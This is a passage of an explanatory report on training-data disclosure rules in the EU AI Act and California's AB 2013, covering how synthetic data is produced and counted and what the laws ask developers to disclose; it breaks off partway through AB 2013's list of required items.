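# Training-data disclosure rules for AI models and the limits set by synthetic data

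## What is training data, and how much of it do AI models now write?

Training-data disclosure rules are laws that require developers of AI models to publish a description of the data used to train them. The European Union has had such a rule since 2025, and California since 2026. "Training data" here means everything a model learns from. Language models, the AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn mostly from text. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of that text, including web pages, books, encyclopedia articles and computer code.

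Developers now have AI models write a good part of their training data. This text is usually called synthetic data, and the model that produces it is a generator model. A developer describing a training set therefore has to describe both the human sources and what other models did to them, and the two can be hard to separate. For most models, nobody outside the company knows how much of the text is synthetic. The few published figures also count different things because of how developers train a model and where they use other models' output.

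### The stages of training

The first and largest stage is pre-training. The developer gathers a huge amount of text, splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct next token a little more likely. The chipmaker NVIDIA pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model, on 20 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). NVIDIA picked the first 15 trillion for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality. The mix has 19 categories, including web pages, code, mathematics, Wikipedia, academic papers and legal texts.

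After pre-training, a model can continue a document but is poor at following instructions. The later stages, together called post-training, address this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well.

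Post-training uses far fewer tokens than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects the figures for two open models. SmolLM3 went through 11.2 trillion tokens of pre-training and the similar "mid-training" that follows it, then 37.5 billion distinct tokens of post-training, about one three-hundredth as much. For the Olmo 3 family, the figures are roughly 6.1 trillion and 45 billion. A percentage of all tokens therefore barely reflects post-training, the stage that teaches a model how to behave towards its users.

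Reinforcement learning hardly shows up in such counts because the developer prepares problems and a way to score the answers, while the text the model learns from is generated during the training run. For Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the developers gathered mathematics and science questions from expert annotators and open datasets and kept those of moderate difficulty. They also turned bug reports and code changes from GitHub, the code-sharing site, into programming tasks with automatic tests, as *Kimi K2* (2025) describes.

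The training stages also overlap. NVIDIA puts question-and-answer examples like those used in fine-tuning into its pre-training mix, so "pre-training data" no longer means only documents.

### How models produce training data

Rewritten web pages are the largest kind of synthetic text by volume in the reports that give volumes. A generator model restates a page, for example as a list of questions and answers or in the tone of a teacher. For factual text, Moonshot prompts the generator to use a particular style or point of view. The generator rewrites a long document one segment at a time, with the earlier segments as context, and software joins the rewritten segments. An automatic check then compares the meaning of the result with that of the source.

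NVIDIA did this on a much larger scale for a smaller model in the same family. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how the company used five prompts to rewrite pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA generated the text with a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which it also used to translate pages from nine languages into English. After training had begun, the company noticed that its quality filter had let through uninformative translations such as adverts and small talk. It removed about 10.6% of the tokens before publishing the dataset, so the public version differs slightly from the one the model trained on.

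AI models also write some of the code used as training data. NVIDIA had a Qwen model rewrite all its Python files in a cleaner style and convert them into another programming language, C++. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists code reviews, rewritten programs, translations between programming languages and educational explanations among the synthetic parts of its corpus.

A second method gives the generator model a topic or a passage and has it write something new. An early example is Microsoft's small model phi-1.5. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that the model's developers chose 20,000 topics and used them to generate about 20 billion tokens of "textbook-like" text. The human material used as a starting point is called seed data, and how much of it survives in the output varies a lot. For one set of science questions in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA filtered a web collection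 down to about 14 million advanced documents and sampled 4.5 million of them across subjects. It showed each document to a large Qwen model and asked it to write a hard graduate-level question that was inspired by the document but made sense without it. The same model then answered the question without seeing the document. The finished 4.3 million examples, totaling 31.7 billion tokens, contain the question, the reasoning and the answer, but none of the seed text. For a related dataset, NVIDIA kept a piece of the source document and attached short questions to it. Both datasets are "synthetic data from web seeds", but a publisher could hope to find its own sentences only in the second.

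Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. In its simple form, the developer collects problems, has the stronger model solve them step by step, and trains the other model on the solutions. NVIDIA (2026) describes the training data for Nemotron 3 Ultra in its model card, the public fact sheet that comes with a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is listed there as the source of competition-mathematics proofs in the post-training data. DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model from the same company, generated 40 billion tokens of pre-training material seeded with competition mathematics.

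A model can also shape another model's training in a less familiar way. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teacher models, each for one domain. The main model then attempted tasks, and the teachers gave guidance on every token it wrote. Because this guidance consists of numbers attached to the main model's own text, a list of documents would not show it.

Models also grade answers used in training, a job that developers once gave mostly to paid people. A grading model supplies preferences and may add no text to the training data. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft took prompts from public datasets, added some about safety, and collected answers from two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and from Phi-4 itself. GPT-4o then scored the answers for accuracy, style and detail, which produced about 850,000 pairs. Phi-4 was trained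 to imitate the higher-scoring answer in each pair. Moonshot had its model Kimi K2 compare its own answers two at a time against written criteria, for tasks such as creative writing that have no answer key.

That leaves the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Suppose Kimi K2 gets a mathematics problem and produces four attempts, of which one is right. The right one scores 1, the others 0, so the average is 0.25. Moonshot's training objective pushes each attempt towards the point where

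log (new probability ÷ old probability) = (score − average score) ÷ τ

with τ a constant that limits how far the model moves in one step. If τ were 1, the update would aim to make the right attempt about twice as likely and each wrong one about a fifth less likely. Then the model makes fresh attempts and the cycle repeats. The old attempts have done their work by then, and a developer has no training reason to keep them.

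In practice, developers combine these methods. To build its data for teaching tool use, Moonshot started with more than 3,000 real software tools and more than 20,000 invented by a model. Models wrote the tasks, played the users, imitated the tools' responses and judged the results. Moonshot used only the successful runs for fine-tuning. For programming, where a simulated tool might get the facts wrong, it also ran real code in real environments.

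### Published figures on the synthetic share

Phi-4 is the best-documented case, though it is now an old one. Abdin and colleagues published the whole pre-training mix, which very few developers have done since. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It gives the amount of synthetic text that the data company DatologyAI generated for Trinity Large and the smaller models in its family, but not the percentage of the final mix that this text makes up.

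| Model | Pre-training tokens | Published information on synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, December 2024 (Abdin and colleagues) | about 10 trillion | 40% synthetic, 15% rewritten web pages, and an unstated part of the 20% that is code |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 (*Kimi K2*) | 15.5 trillion | Method described; no share in the data section |
| Trinity Large, February 2026 (Sirovatka and colleagues) | 17 trillion, drawn from a mix of 20 trillion | More than 8 trillion tokens generated, 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text; no share |
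| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*) | 20 trillion | Filtered and synthetic web text together: about 49% of the first phase, 38% of the second |

If all the text that DatologyAI generated went into the 20-trillion-token mix, about two fifths of Trinity Large's training data would be synthetic. The report does not state whether all of it did, so this figure is a guess.

Even Phi-4's clear figures depend on whether one counts repetitions. Microsoft showed the model 290 billion distinct tokens of synthetic text almost 14 times over, and 1.3 trillion distinct tokens of ordinary web text little more than once. So synthetic text and rewrites together make up 55% of what the model saw in training but only about 18% of the distinct text in the collection. A regulator who asked for "the size of the synthetic dataset" would get the smaller figure, though the larger one is a better guide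 to what shaped the model.

How much training data counts as synthetic depends on the definition, and the disclosure laws set their own. NVIDIA used Phi-4 to clean up web pages that contained code, removing menus and other clutter and tidying the equations. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes the resulting 428 billion tokens as code extracted from Common Crawl, while NVIDIA's model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra lists a dataset of the same size, source and generator model under synthetic data. Either label is reasonable for pages that people wrote and a model cleaned, so the choice of wording can determine whether 428 billion tokens count as synthetic. Models can also influence training data without writing any of it. Microsoft selected much of Phi-4's human-written web text with small classifiers that it had trained on about a million judgements by a language model.

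The model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra supports a rough lower bound on how much of its training data is synthetic. It lists about 50 synthetic datasets for pre-training, names the models that generated them, and gives sizes for about 30 of the datasets. Those sizes add up to about 1.6 trillion tokens, so at least 11% of the 14.8 trillion tokens in the stated training collection are synthetic. The true share is probably much higher, because the other 20 or so datasets have their size listed as "Undisclosed". One of these is Common Crawl text from the same small Qwen model that produced the 2.1 trillion rewritten tokens for the Nano model. NVIDIA describes the supervised fine-tuning data as synthetic in every subject it lists, from code to general knowledge.

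Other developers then reuse published datasets. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train Motif 3, a model with a strong emphasis on Korean, comes from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, according to *Motif 3* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Korean company SK Telecom also drew mainly on these collections when it updated the English web text and code for its own model. An unknown fraction of both models' training text was therefore written by Qwen, Phi and other models that neither developer ran to produce it. Reuse can also bring licence conditions. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that anyone who releases a model trained on NVIDIA's synthetic question-and-answer set, which Qwen and DeepSeek models wrote, has to follow the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

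### Why developers use synthetic data

Moonshot's first reason for rewriting text is that high-quality human text is running short relative to what large models need. Repeating the same page teaches a model less each time and encourages it to memorise, while rewriting the page lets the model learn more from it. Moonshot tested this on an early version of Kimi K2, using encyclopedia text and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model answered 23.8% of the questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one rewritten version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewritten versions. Most of the gain came with the first rewrite, and in the real training run Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

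Cost is most important as a reason to use synthetic data for things that people seldom write down. Few web pages record an assistant working through forty steps with a booking system and a spreadsheet, and building real environments for such work is expensive and complex and raises privacy problems. Simulation avoids much of that. Cost is a weaker reason to generate ordinary text. Abdin and colleagues say their synthetic data is not a cheap substitute for human data, and they put heavy effort into cleaning the seeds from which a model generated it, because small errors in a seed badly damaged the resulting text.

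Developers wanted control over the content of training data. A person who writes up a mathematics solution may put the answer first, having found it by going back and forth on paper. A model that learns to predict this text from left to right then has to produce the answer before any of the reasoning. A generator model writes the steps in an order that another model can follow. Developers also wanted control over format, because a model may fail to produce a fact in a chat if the fact appears only in forum posts in its training data. Rewriting the fact in the style of a chat makes the model more likely to produce it there.

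Control also lets a developer target a specific weakness. NVIDIA trained an unfinished Nano model on another 100 billion tokens, which included its new legal datasets. Many of these datasets were exercises that Qwen had written from court opinions and contracts. The model's average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. Several of the exercises closely resemble LegalBench tasks, so part of that gain may come from practice with the test's format. The gain is still large for 4.3 billion tokens of legal data, a small fraction of the training data.

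Synthetic data works especially well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the results. Microsoft ran tests on the synthetic code it used to train Phi-4. When a question it had collected lacked a reliable answer, Microsoft generated several and kept the majority answer. A developer can generate a million candidate solutions, discard those that fail and keep a mostly correct dataset, which isn't possible with history essays.

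Microsoft found one limit of synthetic data when Abdin and colleagues trained an experimental 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic data alone. Compared with Phi-3-medium, an earlier model of similar size, the experimental model scored 12 points higher on a programming test but almost 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Models trained only on synthetic data also made up more facts. Microsoft therefore kept some ordinary web text in Phi-4's training data, even though models trained on mixes with more synthetic data had scored slightly higher on average in trial runs.

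A developer's own trials are always designed for the model it is about to build. The best independent check on whether synthetic data helps in general is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which trained more than 1,000 models under one protocol on web text, rewritten web text, generated textbooks and mixtures of these, then measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen. Given enough data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text learned to predict as well as those trained on web text alone, five to ten times faster. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbook-style text alone did worse in many subject areas, especially when there was little of it. The best proportion of rewritten text varied with model size and data supply but tended to settle near 30%.

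Phi-4's 55% looks high next to that, but only 15 points of it are rewrites, and the two groups had different goals. Microsoft mostly wanted high scores on exam-like tests of reasoning, where exercises help, while the study measured prediction across all sorts of text. The study found mixed evidence on model collapse, the decline that some researchers expect when models learn from other models' output. Rewritten text showed no sign of it in a single round of training, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the predicted patterns.

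## Why have governments asked developers to disclose training data?

OpenAI published the composition of the training data for its language model GPT-3 in 2020, but not for GPT-4 in 2023. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) says leading developers stopped describing their data to gain an edge over rivals. *AB 2013* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that became California's disclosure law, quotes OpenAI as giving "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding the information. Supporters of the California law later cited safety in court as a reason for disclosure.

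The committee cites a 2023 conclusion by Schaul and colleagues that many developers don't document their training data, even internally, because they fear finding personal information, copyrighted works and other material taken without consent.

Researchers had meanwhile proposed standard documents to accompany a dataset and explain where it came from and what it contains. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed "data statements" for language datasets in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets", and others proposed "nutrition labels". Using them was voluntary, but the proposals influenced the later debate about the law. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed?*, drew on datasheets and data statements when they drafted a disclosure form for the EU.

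### Transparency before the laws applied

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives AI companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their main models as of May 2025, before either disclosure law applied. Of the 100 points, 34 concern what goes into building a model, and 20 of those concern data. A company can earn some of those 20 by, for example, naming its largest sources of web, licensed, user and synthetic data, or giving the mix of languages.

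The average company earned 9.2 of the 34 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI earned at most 3 each, so none of them earned more than 3 of the 20 points for data. Midjourney and Mistral earned no points. IBM earned all 34, which makes it hard to argue that a commercial developer cannot disclose this information.

The average total score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The fall partly reflects a harder test, since Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Only 7 companies prepared their own reports, down from 14, and companies that do so tend to score higher. But some companies did withdraw information. For example, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Refusing to take part is not a reliable sign of secrecy, since NVIDIA declined but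 publishes more about its training data than almost any other company.

Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve matters in many of these areas. They suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. Open Future points out that a company that opens its datasets may attract scrutiny that less open rivals avoid. A legal duty to disclose removes part of that disadvantage because it applies to every company.

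### Who wanted disclosure, and for what

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains why. The main statement of purpose for California's law, AB 2013, comes from its author, Assembly Member Jacqui Irwin. More arguments have since come from a lawsuit over AB 2013, which xAI filed against California in December 2025. Supporters of the law filed briefs with the appeals court in July 2026.

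The EU rule began as a response to copyright concerns. Warso and colleagues trace it to amendments from the European Parliament, which responded to organisations of authors and other rightholders. EU law lets companies mine text and data automatically if the material is lawfully accessible and the rightholder has not opted out, and the AI Act treats training generative models as this kind of mining. A newspaper can therefore forbid training on its articles, but it can't tell whether a developer complied without knowing whether the developer collected them. If a summary names the newspaper's site and says when the data was collected, the newspaper can check whether that was after it opted out and decide whether to sue.

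American publishers wanted the same information. In 2023 a group that included the Associated Press and Gannett called on regulators to require transparency about all training sets. Copyright cases can involve large sums, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion.

Privacy advocates make a similar argument about personal data. Europeans have a right to see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them, but they first have to know that the company holds it. Some developers had claimed they couldn't specify what personal data their training sets contained. Warso and colleagues reply that the European Data Protection Board does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and that researchers have built search indexes over large training collections. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 2013* (2024), the California Assembly Committee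 on Privacy and Consumer Protection added that removing data from a finished model meant retraining it from scratch.

The European Commission hopes only that people will find it useful to see in one summary what a developer scraped from the web and what it collected from its own users. Someone could learn from the summary that a developer scraped a forum where she used to post, but she would still have to ask the developer whether her posts were included.

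A flaw in a model's training data can spread to every product that uses the model. The Commission wants businesses that build on someone else's model to be able to judge the diversity of its data and take steps against discrimination or poor coverage of languages and cultures. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, gives the example of a diagnostic model trained only on patients over a certain age. Such a model may miss life-threatening symptoms in younger people, and a hospital that knew about the gap could test for it before using the model. The California Labor Federation argued for disclosure on behalf of workers, whose employers may use AI to make hiring decisions and rate performance.

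For researchers, the usual example is LAION-5B, a public collection of images for training AI. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 entries in it as suspected child sexual abuse material, and third parties later confirmed much of this. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the public knows about the images only because outside researchers could inspect the dataset. That is a good argument for giving researchers access to data, but neither law does so. A summary would have helped identify which developers had trained on LAION-5B. If the same images had been in a company's private collection, a summary would probably not have revealed them.

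Researchers also want to know which data caused which behaviour. Open Future suggests that researchers studying why models make up facts could use information about the subjects a dataset covers. Warso and colleagues add that nobody can replicate an experiment on a model without good documentation of its training data.

California's main reason for requiring disclosure was to help consumers. Irwin argued that confidence in AI had not grown as fast as its use, and that people could use information about training data to compare products, decide whether to trust them or make up for their shortcomings. This included information about whether a developer had used synthetic data to fill gaps. The Assembly committee said this could matter to buyers because synthetic data can miss real-world complexity, introduce biases and lead to model collapse. It quoted a magazine's account of an experiment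 in which each new model was trained on the output of the last, and the tenth answered a prompt about historical English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits.

Developers normally train on a mix of synthetic and human text, and whether any sign of model collapse then appears depends on the kind of synthetic text. A buyer therefore learns little about a model's quality from knowing only that its training data included synthetic text.

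The Commission's interest in synthetic data has more to do with competition. It wants users and companies to be able to find out whether a developer trained its model on the output of another publicly available model, in particular through distillation. A company could then learn from a rival's summary that its own model was used, which it might otherwise only suspect. The Commission also wants people to know when a developer trains on data from its own products, partly so that they can avoid being locked in to one supplier. Open Future argues that disclosure would help competition because start-ups could learn where to find and license good data.

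### The safety case for frontier models

These purposes mostly concern people's rights and the quality of products. Some supporters of AB 2013 also argue that disclosure would reduce the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, makes this argument most clearly in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, written before the group filed its brief. The paper argues that removing certain kinds of training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this.

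The idea is presumably that a model can't easily pass on what it never learned. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and someone may find a way to extract it. An outsider who asks a dangerous question and gets no useful answer cannot be sure which kind of model they are dealing with. A sufficiently specific and accurate description of what the developer removed would help them find out.

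CAIDP, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and several AI researchers filed a brief listing problems that undisclosed data can hide and that nobody can reliably assess from a model's outputs alone, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One is benchmark contamination, where test questions end up in the training data and the model scores better than it should. This matters for safety when people rely on test scores to decide what a model can do. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between test questions and training data. Another problem is "synthetic feedback loops", in which models learn from the output of models.

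The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sets out public interests in consumer protection, public health, child safety and privacy. The health argument, which comes closest to a concern about how models behave, is that the public should know whether a developer used data associated with suicidal thoughts or "AI psychosis", or selected data to prevent such harm. This part of the brief leaves out catastrophic risks, although the signatories include Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and several groups that work on the risks of advanced AI, among them Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Secure AI Project. The reason may be that a court brief has to defend a law on interests that the state can plausibly claim.

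The signers also cared about the case for a reason that has little to do with training data. Whitmer and Rashkovich, who work for the group that organised the brief, warn that a win for xAI would give companies a way to attack other transparency laws. They name California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both deal directly with frontier models.

Copyright had much more influence than safety on the EU rule. Recital 107, the passage in the AI Act's preamble that explains the training-data summary, lists copyright holders among those the summary should help and mentions no danger from the models. The Commission lists intellectual property first among its reasons. When it decided how much detail to require, it asked whether someone needed the information to exercise a right under EU law. A publisher with an infringement claim meets that test far more easily than a scientist worried about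 biological weapons. The Commission's closest reference to safety is its hope that researchers will be able to evaluate "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used".

The structure of the AI Act partly explains this. Developers of the most advanced models have separate duties to assess and reduce risks. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, can also require them to provide information about their datasets, so legislators did not need the public summary for that work.

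In California, the two committees discussed bias, privacy and child abuse images as well as copyright, while Irwin's statement was about consumer confidence. Neither committee discussed the risk that a model might help someone build a weapon.

### Developers' objections

xAI told the court that it would need to spend substantial time and money finding, cataloguing and summarising information about its datasets, and that the cost would be higher for older models, as reported in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reply that developers already track this information and publish it in model cards. They add that xAI, recently valued at $250 billion, has already posted a disclosure under the law and is still in business.

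The argument about model cards is weak. AB 2013 would add very little if developers already published the information, but the Transparency Index, which the same brief cites, shows that xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic published almost none of it. The cost may well be real for a company that never documented its data. The Assembly committee accepted one version of this objection, that developers of existing systems might have no record of when they first and last used a dataset. A later draft of the bill let developers of older systems rely on information reasonably available to them.

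The more serious objection is that developers would lose a competitive advantage. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers compete partly through their skill in choosing data. In its complaint, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Open Future answers that EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is in fact secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A dataset that anyone can download does not meet the first condition. A summary does not let a rival reconstruct the data, and the public interest can sometimes justify disclosing even a real trade secret.

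This reply works well for the names of public datasets, since a rival learns almost nothing from knowing that a developer used Common Crawl. A rival could learn a lot from the exact proportions of the data mix, the choice of generator models and the prompts used to rewrite text, which developers run expensive experiments to get right.

The Assembly committee worried that competitors could combine individually harmless details to work out what a developer had trained on, so it proposed replacing a description of each dataset with a "high-level summary" of all the datasets. The Commission also limits the detail it requires. It does not ask for the exact mix of sources and accepts very broad ranges for the amount of data.

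The Chamber of Commerce also doubted that disclosure would do much good, since training on certain data does not guarantee that a model will perform well at a given task. That is true, and buyers still have to test the model, but supporters of disclosure can fairly answer that knowing the data helps buyers decide what to test. Buyers need detailed disclosures for that, and legislators had given up some of the detail to protect trade secrets. Oakland Privacy, a group that supported AB 2013, was concerned that a disclosure technical enough for engineers to use might be worthless to everyone else.

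## What do the disclosure laws require, and what do they ask about synthetic data?

Legislators in the EU and California both settled for a summary that a non-specialist could read. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of a model's training content, which, according to the preamble, should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed". California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary". The European Commission later wrote a form that turns the EU's phrase into specific questions, while California left developers to interpret its phrase themselves.

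### The EU template

The Commission's form, known as the template, is compulsory for every general-purpose model on the EU market, including those that anyone can download for free. It covers every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training. Developers have to report all their data, whether or not copyright protects it. They can leave out documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

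In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model and ticks one of three size bands for each type of content. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The developer also lists the kinds of content (such as fiction, press articles and source code), the languages, and the latest date of collection.

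These bands are very wide. The upper limit of the middle band is ten thousand times its lower limit, and the top band includes Kimi K2, Trinity Large and Nemotron 3 Ultra, which were pre-trained on 15.5 to 20 trillion tokens of text. Repeated passes over the same data presumably don't count, because the Commission asks for the size of the data before training starts. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, but that total counts many of them several times, so the company would probably choose the middle band.

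The second part of the form covers data sources. It requires the most detail on public datasets, meaning collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download for free. The developer has to name and link each "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training, so at most 33 text datasets can qualify. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name the datasets above 300 billion tokens and describe the rest in general terms. It can't split a dataset to get under the limit. But it wouldn't have to name a separate dataset the size of NVIDIA's new legal material, 4.3 billion tokens, although that material probably made a model better at legal tasks.

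Developers have to disclose much less about private data. For material licensed commercially from rightholders, they state whether they used any and whether it is text, images, audio or video. The European Commission's reason is that rightholders already know about the contracts they signed, but this doesn't help a hospital find out whether a model learned from medical journals. For private datasets from other suppliers, such as data brokers, developers must name only those that are already publicly known and can describe the rest in general terms.

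If a developer scrapes websites itself, it names its crawlers (the programs that collect the pages), gives the dates of collection and explains how the crawlers handle paywalls and opt-outs. It also lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped 2 million domains would list 200,000, and a small one 1,000. Developers don't list individual pages or works.

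This list is the most useful part of the form for a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer took its articles, but it covers only the developer's own scraping. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that gets all its web text from there names Common Crawl and not the newspaper's domain. An author's small website is also unlikely to be among the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightholders who ask about unlisted sites, but developers can refuse.

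In *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, Kochetkov (2026) examined 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents, mostly from the EU and the United States. He concludes that the summary is the only routine way for European rightholders to learn whether a developer respected their opt-outs. He also argues that its level of detail suits a regulator better than the people who would have to act on it.

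The developer must answer two yes-or-no questions about user data: whether it trained on people's conversations with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it must describe them in general terms. For example, a company that used data from its email service and social network would have to mention both, but not how much data it took or from whom. A final category covers all other data, such as books the developer scanned and answers it paid people to write or rate.

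The third part covers how developers processed their data. They describe how they respected opt-outs from text and data mining, and how they removed content that is illegal under EU law, in particular child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. These descriptions add little to the safety argument about weapons, which depends on knowing whether a developer removed dangerous scientific knowledge. Most papers on pathogens and toxic chemicals are legal to publish, so a developer that filtered them out has no duty to mention it. The Commission also excludes from this part data selection meant to make a model more capable.

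### Synthetic data in the EU template

Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data that the developer created, or had someone create, to train the model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". The Commission's examples are distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning. Using AI to "clean or enrich" data doesn't count. One of the Commission's examples of enrichment is writing text descriptions for a collection of photographs.

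Several methods that developers have described are easy to classify under this definition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote mathematics proofs for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is distillation. GPT-4o scored pairs of answers for Phi-4, which is AI feedback, even though the scores added no text. NVIDIA used Phi-4 only to clean up web pages, so the resulting 428 billion tokens would probably fall outside the section.

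A developer with synthetic data to report has to provide:

- the type of content, such as text or images
- the name of each general-purpose model that generated the data, if that model is on the market, with a link to its own public summary where one exists
- information about any other AI models that generated data, including the developer's own unreleased models

Someone who reads that a model learned from DeepSeek's output could follow the link to DeepSeek's summary, see what that model had learned from, and repeat the step for any generator listed there. For now, readers will often reach a model that has no summary, because developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models such as GPT-4o, which came out in 2024.

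The rule for other models is looser. The developer has to give a general description of those models' training data, but only if it knows what the data was, and only as far as the information is needed for people to exercise their rights or to stop developers from getting around the rest of the form. Suppose a company trains an in-house model on a publisher's archive, has that model rewrite the archive, and trains its commercial model on the rewritten version alone. The company could otherwise fill in the form for the commercial model without mentioning the archive, but this rule requires it to give some account of the in-house model's data. It is unclear how detailed a "general" description must be, and the developer makes the first judgement about what people need.

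What a developer must disclose also depends on where it got its synthetic data. If it hired another company to generate the data, as the developer of Trinity Large did with DatologyAI, it reports the data in section 2.5. If it downloaded a public dataset, it reports the data under public datasets, where it has no duty to name the generator. The developer of Motif 3, which relied mostly on NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, could name and link those collections without mentioning the Qwen models that generated much of the text. A reader would have to find the generators in NVIDIA's documentation, and other dataset suppliers may not publish that information.

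Developers do not have to state how much of the data is synthetic, or which seed data and prompts they used.

### EU dates, updates and fines

The duty to publish took effect on 2 August 2025. A developer has to post the summary on its website by the day the model goes on the EU market, and wherever else it distributes the model. Developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. These models probably include Microsoft's Phi-4 and Moonshot's first Kimi K2. For these older models, developers may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to find, but they have to point out the gaps and justify them.

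Training often continues after release. If the new data changes what the summary should contain, the developer must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies another developer's model heavily enough becomes the legal provider of the modified model. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, that company describes only the data it used for the modification and names the original model. A reader may therefore need two or three summaries to learn what data the model was trained on.

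The AI Office could not enforce these rules for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €3 billion for one with a turnover of €100 billion.

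The AI Office checks whether a developer filled in the form correctly. It will not search the data for a particular work, although it can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Just before the office's enforcement powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that it would probably start with safety and security, so checks on summaries may come later.

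### California's AB 2013

The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems and services released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. Developers must post documentation on their websites before each release and each "substantial modification", meaning an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. Retraining and fine-tuning can both qualify.

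A company that fine-tunes someone else's model for its own chatbot can therefore count as a developer. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) advises companies that materially modify other developers' models to check whether the law covers them. The law has no exception for small businesses.

The summary has to include twelve kinds of information:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
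2. how the datasets further the intended purpose of the system
3. the number of data points, which can be a general range, with estimates for datasets that keep changing
4. the types of data points, meaning the kinds of labels or, for data without labels, its general characteristics
5. whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
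6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
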